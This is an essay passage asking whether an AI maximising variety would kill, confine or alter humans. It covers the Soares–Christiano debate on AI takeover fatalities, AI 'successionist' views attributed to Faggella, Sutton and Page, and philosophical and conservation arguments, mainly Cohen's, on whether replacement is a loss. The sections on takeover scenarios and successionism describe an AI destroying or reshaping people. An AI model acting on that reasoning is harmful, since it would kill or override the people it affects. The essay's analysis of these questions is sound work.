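In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI that was indifferent to people would destroy them. Such an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, Earth would freeze. It would trade with people only until it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". Humans might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first.

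The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that it was wrong to assume complete indifference. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they care about only slightly, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When the gain is so small, even a very weak preference about people would decide whether the AI killed them. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%.

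If the AI's total score is 1 and falls in proportion to the sunlight it gives up, sparing Earth lowers that score by 0.00000000045. The AI will spare Earth if it values doing so at more than that. An AI that cared almost entirely about variety, but also slightly about people, could therefore still keep them. A maximiser as premise 1 defines it places exactly zero value on sparing Earth, so Yudkowsky's reply holds.

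Christiano's figures are for a society of AIs that has time to wait. He thought the most likely way for people to die was in a war between AIs, where moving a few days faster could decide who got most of the resources. Keeping people alive might then make one side lose. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt similarly treats survival as depending on how much an AI cares about people and how much it would have to give up to protect them while industry expands, perhaps fast enough to boil the oceans.

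Soares agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He didn't find this reassuring, because the AI might build an improved imitation and care for that instead. He compared it to people who want to preserve nature but would also like to end the suffering of wild animals. If they got their way completely, the result would still be green and full of creatures, but it wouldn't be the nature that exists now.

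### What it would mean to be kept

So far, "keeping humans" has covered several very different outcomes. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values people as relics of its own history. They think such an AI is very unlikely, and that even if it existed, it might preserve human brains "in amber", save a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged, or occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting.

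Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know in which humanity continues. An AI records everyone, kills them and spreads through space until it meets distant aliens, who buy a copy of the record and run the people in it for their own purposes. Those people could then debate whether everyone had technically died, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count this as a happy ending.

Even a living colony might be run like a zoo. An AI that wanted only to keep the human type in existence would need enough people to avoid inbreeding and a way to stop them from leaving or dying out. It would have no reason to give them a say in how they lived.

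Even an AI that wanted all 8 billion people to survive wouldn't have to leave Earth as it is. At 100 watts each, their bodies use 800 billion watts in total, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Feeding people takes much more than that today, because growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but an AI could probably make food more efficiently. It could keep everyone alive in sealed buildings and replace most of their former surroundings, including the forests and oceans, with other things.

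A maximiser of variety would also have reason to change the people it kept. Suppose it counts individuals, and any two people in the colony of 8,000 are 0.01 apart. Everyone after the first person would together add about 80 to Weitzman's V. If the AI altered them until any two were 0.5 apart, they would add about 4,000, fifty times as much. It could edit their genes, give each family its own language, or raise each child in different surroundings. Alexander worried that a curious AI would experiment on people to learn about them, but this AI would do it to make them less alike, even if it learned nothing.

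In Greenblatt's view, changing people into something totally different without their informed consent is effectively killing them. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer*, however, asks the AI to improve human minds as far as it considers safe, which leaves the AI to decide how different the improved people will be.

The poster's worry about contaminated data might protect some people from this. An AI that wanted to know what humans were like by nature could leave one group alone and alter the rest. But whenever people from two altered groups learned each other's songs, or married and had children, the groups would become a little more alike, and the AI would have a reason to keep them apart.

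## Whether a more varied world without humans would be a loss

The first four premises of the replacement argument concern what an AI would do. Premise 5, that replacing humans would be a loss, is a value judgement, and someone can accept the other four and still reject it. Anyone who thinks variety is the only thing good in itself must reject it. On that view, if rebuilding the Earth without people raises its variety score from 100 to 130, as in the earlier example, replacement is an improvement.

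### Diversity as the only good

The view that variety can be good without anyone to experience it is consistent and has some intuitive support. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. If beauty can be good without anyone to enjoy it, perhaps variety can be too. Moore had moved away from this view by 1912, when he wrote in *Ethics* that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

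The position also has consequences that nearly everyone would reject. The guinea worm is a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside a person and takes weeks to come out through the skin. It infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s, and a public health campaign has cut that to a few dozen or fewer. Someone who valued only variety would have to count the loss of the species as a reason to leave the worm alone, and couldn't count the patients' pain as a reason to eradicate it. They would also have to welcome a new kind of torture if it differed enough from the old kinds.

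### People who would welcome a successor

Some people look forward to AI replacing humanity, but they usually want more from the replacement than variety. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the "worthy successor" that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a worthy successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. He told the audience that they could either tie their moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions. He compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggests that there may be better torches.

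Vox uses the term "AI successionists" for people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and that humans should hand the world over to it, even if humanity dies out as a result. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium.

Faggella also values "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers that living things have or could develop. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe something similar, summarises Faggella as saying that people have a duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. A growing range of powers is a kind of variety. But Faggella also wants the successor to be conscious, so neither a planet of rearranged boulders nor a chip full of puzzle answers would qualify.

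Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, come closer to maximising a single quantity. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that surveys views on the end of humanity, describes them as wanting as much intelligence in the universe as possible, with no preference for human minds and few demands about what the intelligence does. They also talk about increasing entropy. In the comments, one reader explained that entropy is only a sign of being on the right track, as money is for followers of Ayn Rand. Another thought they must really mean complexity. Which they mean matters, because something can have high entropy without being complex, as steam does.

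According to the same essay, e/acc supporters don't worry about successors that feel nothing, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. That prediction could be wrong. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander fears that only a small subset of useful ways of processing information may be conscious.

In an October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, David Price called several prominent technologists "cheerful apocalyptics" (summarised in Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). One of them is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. When Price asked about AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about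 human DNA". The comparison supports letting AIs outlive people but not letting them kill people, since parents don't accept that from children either.

Larry Page and Musk disagreed about the same point. Musk repeated the story in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Fortune (2026) dates the meeting to 2015. Most versions of the story come from Musk, but the physicist Max Tegmark gives a milder one in *Life 3.0* (2017), based on an argument between the two at a party. In Tegmark's account, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, expected it to turn out well, and accused Musk of being "specieist".

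Speciesism means giving someone's interests less weight because of their species. The charge has some merit if a future AI can suffer or enjoy things, but refusing to be killed isn't speciesist. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious, cultured and far more advanced than people, but he expects even Page would want humanity to fight back. He also asks whether Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't take over by force.

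Musk has since moved some way towards Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls a 2014 tweet in which he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Two months later, in the *God Coded* interview, he declined to reduce humanity to that role, because people have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence hasn't. That is a good reason to keep people as a backup, but it would no longer apply once the machines had proved reliable too.

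The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists want to become humanity's successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. These technologists expect humans to disappear but are not successionists, since they object to AIs that would displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres doubts that ordinary humans would last long in either case, because altered humans would want the resources too.

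### Variety with order, unity or consciousness

Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, tried to say what makes one possible world better than another. In the *Monadology* (1714) he equates the greatest perfection with as much variety and order as possible. According to the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), God chose the world that is simplest in its hypotheses and richest in phenomena, so that a few laws produce a great deal. Leibniz also thought it foolish to multiply a single good thing, and in the *Theodicy* (1710) he mocks the idea of owning a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

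Leibniz's standard would exclude many replacements, such as warm water, which has too little order, or a galaxy of identical robots, which has no variety. But if an AI wrote a short set of rules from which millions of strange creatures developed, they would have enough order and variety to satisfy Leibniz, and might have more of both than people do. However, he says in the *Discourse* that minds are the most perfect beings and take up the least room, because one mind's virtue doesn't get in the way of another's. That gives the AI a reason to make minds, though it could probably fit them into something smaller than a human body.

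In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick similarly ties a thing's intrinsic value to its organic unity, which increases with the diversity of its material and with how tightly that material is unified. A good novel has plenty of both, whereas a drawer of odd buttons has very little unity and a stack of identical plates has very little diversity.

People do well by this standard, since each combines decades of sights, quarrels, skills and plans in one life. But a mind with the senses of a bat, a shark and a radio telescope would have more to combine. The world's 8 billion people are also only loosely connected with each other, so an AI that wanted organic unity might prefer to merge them into one enormous mind.

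In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick invented the utility monster, which gains so much more happiness from eating people than they lose that a maximiser of happiness would feed everyone to it. We can just as easily imagine a similar monster for a maximiser of organic unity. In Nozick's book, rights protect individuals by limiting what anyone may do to them for the sake of a better total.

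Adding consciousness to the list excludes more replacements, including what may be the worst one, a society full of advanced technology and complex structures in which nobody is conscious. *Unpicking Extinction* cites Nick Bostrom's description of such a society. Alexander would also want the successors to be distinct individuals who care about art, science and philosophy, and his lizard-people could meet all of those conditions.

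None of these standards can rule out replacement altogether, because each lists general features that something non-human could always have more of. Vidal and Delahaye's ethics of organised complexity cannot rule it out either, for the same reason. To do so, a standard would have to mention humans, give people rights, or give some weight to the fact that they already exist.

### Cohen's reason to keep what exists

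The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the last of these. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A maximiser would exchange a painting or a person for anything that had more value. Cohen thinks that the things themselves matter, as well as the value they have. He calls conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value to keep the things that have it.

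He gives three considerations:

- *Particular valuing*: people value a thing as the particular thing it is, as well as for how good it is.
- *Personal valuing*: people value something because of its relation to them. Cohen had an eraser that he had kept since his first lectureship, worn from a cube almost to a ball, and he didn't want a better one.
- *The given*: people should accept some things as they find them instead of shaping everything to their purposes.

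Suppose a museum owned a good seventeenth-century landscape, and a living artist could paint a slightly better picture over it. Most people would tell her to find another canvas, even if they agreed that her picture would be better. In the same way, someone can agree that the Earth would score 130 for variety without people and still have a reason to leave it at 100.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's bias as not absolute, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. The bias might outweigh an improvement in the score from 100 to 130 but not an improvement to a billion. But premise 5 is only that replacement would be a loss, and on Cohen's view a change can be an improvement overall and still involve a real loss. Many people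 feel this way about demolishing an old station to build a hospital.

His argument also bears on an AI that alters people instead of removing them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, try to develop it into a case against human enhancement, but conclude that it doesn't support a sweeping objection. Some enhancements would preserve valuable features that people might otherwise lose, such as an old person's memory. That defence wouldn't apply to an AI that edited families until they had as little in common as possible.

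Critics have asked whether the bias is just a mistake. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave one group of students a mug and another group a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. In the mug group 89% kept the mug, and in the other group 90% kept the chocolate. Since Knetsch had decided who got what, the students seem to have preferred whatever they already had. Psychologists call this status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. People who think it would be bad to change something in one direction are asked whether the opposite change would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present arrangement is the best one.

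We might apply the test to humans by starting with someone who thinks it would be terrible for lizard-people to replace humanity. If lizard-people had been here first, would it have been good to replace them with humans? Most people would probably say no to that as well, so their objection to replacing humanity can't depend on humans being better.

Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that this pattern can be entirely rational. If rationality only requires a person's preferences to fit together, someone can consistently prefer keeping what exists to creating an equal or somewhat better substitute. If rationality also requires good reasons for a preference, Cohen may have supplied one. The person who says no twice in the lizard-people example has a principle, which is that nobody should destroy valuable beings to make room for others. The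 principle gives humans no special status, and it would have protected the lizard-people too. (It doesn't do much for Knetsch's students, because a swap leaves both the mug and the chocolate in existence.)

A more serious difficulty for Cohen is that his principle may not be needed to explain his examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the best overall outcome can explain many of them by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old landscape is then worth more than the new picture, and the museum is maximising value. Testing this requires a valuable thing with no history and no admirers, such as a snow sculpture that the wind made overnight. If it still seems wrong to flatten it for a slightly better one, Cohen is right. Intuitions about the snow are weaker than those about the landscape,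 which suggests that history accounts for much of the bias but perhaps not all of it.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias by people's attachments. Severing an attachment hurts, so there is a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to. This explains the eraser very well but the end of humanity less well, because an AI that killed everyone instantly would leave nobody to feel the pain. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that some things have properties that directly give us reason to conserve them, regardless of what anyone is attached to or used to.

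Whichever explanation is right, a diversity measure leaves it out, because a similarity matrix records only how alike things are, not which of them existed first, what has happened to them or who loves them.

### Introduced plants on islands

Torres's example of invasive species on an island has real counterparts, which can be used to test whether people who say they value diversity mean it. In *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985), one of the field's founding papers, the biologist Michael Soulé lists "diversity of organisms is good" among its basic values. It has since turned out that settlers and traders increased that diversity on islands by introducing new species.

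Sax, Gaines and Brown (2002), in *Species Invasions Exceed Extinctions on Islands Worldwide*, compared the number of species that islands had lost with the number that had arrived and established themselves. The two numbers roughly balanced for land birds, but plant arrivals far exceeded losses, and the typical island had about twice as many plant species as before. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, report that New Zealand has about 2,065 native plant species and 2,069 introduced ones that now grow wild, with only three natives recorded as extinct.

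The number of plant species in New Zealand has doubled, even though three have been lost. Conservationists have mostly not welcomed this. They pull up introduced plants and poison introduced animals. They also mourn extinct native birds such as the huia, whose males had short, stout bills and whose females had long, curved ones, even though the blackbirds and chaffinches that settlers brought from England may have kept up the number of bird species.

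Some ecologists think this reaction has gone too far. Mark Davis and 18 colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2011 that conservationists should judge species on whether they do harm, not on where they come from. A few weeks later the journal printed a reply from Daniel Simberloff with 141 signatories, who said that conservationists already concentrate on harm and that the harm from introduced species can take decades to appear.

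The island counts don't prove that conservationists value something besides diversity, though, because a count for one island can rise while the world's total falls. The world lost a species when the huia died out, but it didn't gain one when blackbirds were brought to New Zealand, since they already lived in England. Somebody who cared only about the number of species on Earth would therefore also regret what happened to New Zealand's birds. Introductions also make islands more alike, which a planet-wide measure of diversity could detect.

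A better test would be a change that adds species to the whole world. Chris Thomas (2015), in *Rapid acceleration of plant speciation during the Anthropocene*, reports that more new plant species have appeared in Europe over the past three centuries than biologists have recorded as dying out there. Many are hybrids between a native plant and an introduced one. The cordgrass *Spartina anglica*, for example, arose this way on the south coast of England in the nineteenth century. It has spread over mudflats in several countries, and conservation managers in some of them dig it up or spray it.

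They have practical reasons, since the grass takes over the mud where wading birds feed. Even so, hardly anyone thinks a new hybrid species makes up for the loss of an old one, regardless of the species count. The natural explanation is that conservationists value variety, but mainly the variety of particular things with a long history in a particular place. This is closer to Cohen's view than to a maximiser's.

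The philosopher Robert Elliot considers a case where the numbers don't change. *Faking Nature* (1982) is about mining companies that want to dig up sand dunes for minerals and promise to put the landscape back. Elliot thinks that even if they restored every plant and slope perfectly, something valuable would be missing, because the new dunes would have the wrong origin. He compares them to a forged painting that nobody can tell from the original. In another example, he admires a delicate ornament and then learns that its maker killed someone to get the bone for it. Although the ornament looks the same, he no longer values it in the same way.

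The original dunes and the restored ones would have a similarity of 1 in a similarity matrix, so they would count as a single type. An AI could therefore dig up and rebuild every landscape on Earth without changing its score.

Elliot doesn't claim that origin outweighs everything else. He accepts that restored dunes are much better than a pit, and that some natural things, such as diseases, are bad. Part of his argument also depends on the dunes being free of human design, and Paris is not. A weaker point still applies to people, which is that a copy or a superior substitute can lack something that mattered about the original, even if no inspection would reveal what is missing.

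### Killing people and losing humankind

Conservation and ordinary morality differ in how much weight they give to individuals. Soulé wrote that conservation is about the continuity of natural processes and not the welfare of individuals. Between 1997 and 2006, hunters working for conservationists in the Galápagos shot more than 100,000 goats because the goats were eating the plants that giant tortoises depend on. The plan makes sense if the aim is to save kinds, though people who care about animal suffering may object. Hardly anyone would accept a similar plan with humans in place of the goats.

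A person facing replacement could thus complain that the AI is going to kill them and everyone they know, and also that there will be no more humans. *Unpicking Extinction* credits Torres with a related distinction between the process of going extinct and the fact of having gone extinct. Either complaint can arise without the other. The table shows what happens to Weitzman's V in four cases, assuming that humans were unlike everything else in the world.

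| What happens | People killed | Humankind lost | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone and grows 8 billion new people, just as varied | 8 billion | no | none |
| Everyone stays childless and dies of old age | none | yes | falls |
| The AI kills everyone and puts nothing in their place | 8 billion | yes | falls by the same amount |
| The AI replaces everyone with lizard-people, just as varied and just as unlike everything else | 8 billion | yes | none |

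V gives the same result for a peaceful end as for a massacre, and it assigns no penalty to a massacre followed by regrowth. In the last row, V reflects neither complaint.

Even if every person is treated as a separate type, the Leinster–Cobbold formula reflects how different people are from one another but not who they are. If the AI replaced each person with somebody new, and the new people differed from each other and from everything else exactly as much as the old ones did, every number in the formula would stay the same.

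A worthy successor might answer the second complaint for someone who agrees with Faggella about what is worth passing on. It can't answer the first if it comes to power by killing. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* wrote that such an extinction would leave the world to "our murderers", and found it hard to see their own murderer as a worthy successor. The same reader saw nothing obviously bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, since people already have organ transplants and laser eye surgery.

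The second row of the table is the hardest to judge. Nobody dies early, and nobody's rights need be violated if people stay childless by choice. Some people would still think it sad that nobody would ever again speak Portuguese or play the cello. Leibniz considered a similar question about lions in the *Theodicy*. He was sure that God values a man more than a lion, but not that God would prefer one man to the whole of lion-kind. So he thought that a kind could matter a great deal, perhaps even more than a person of another kind, though he had no formula for comparing them.
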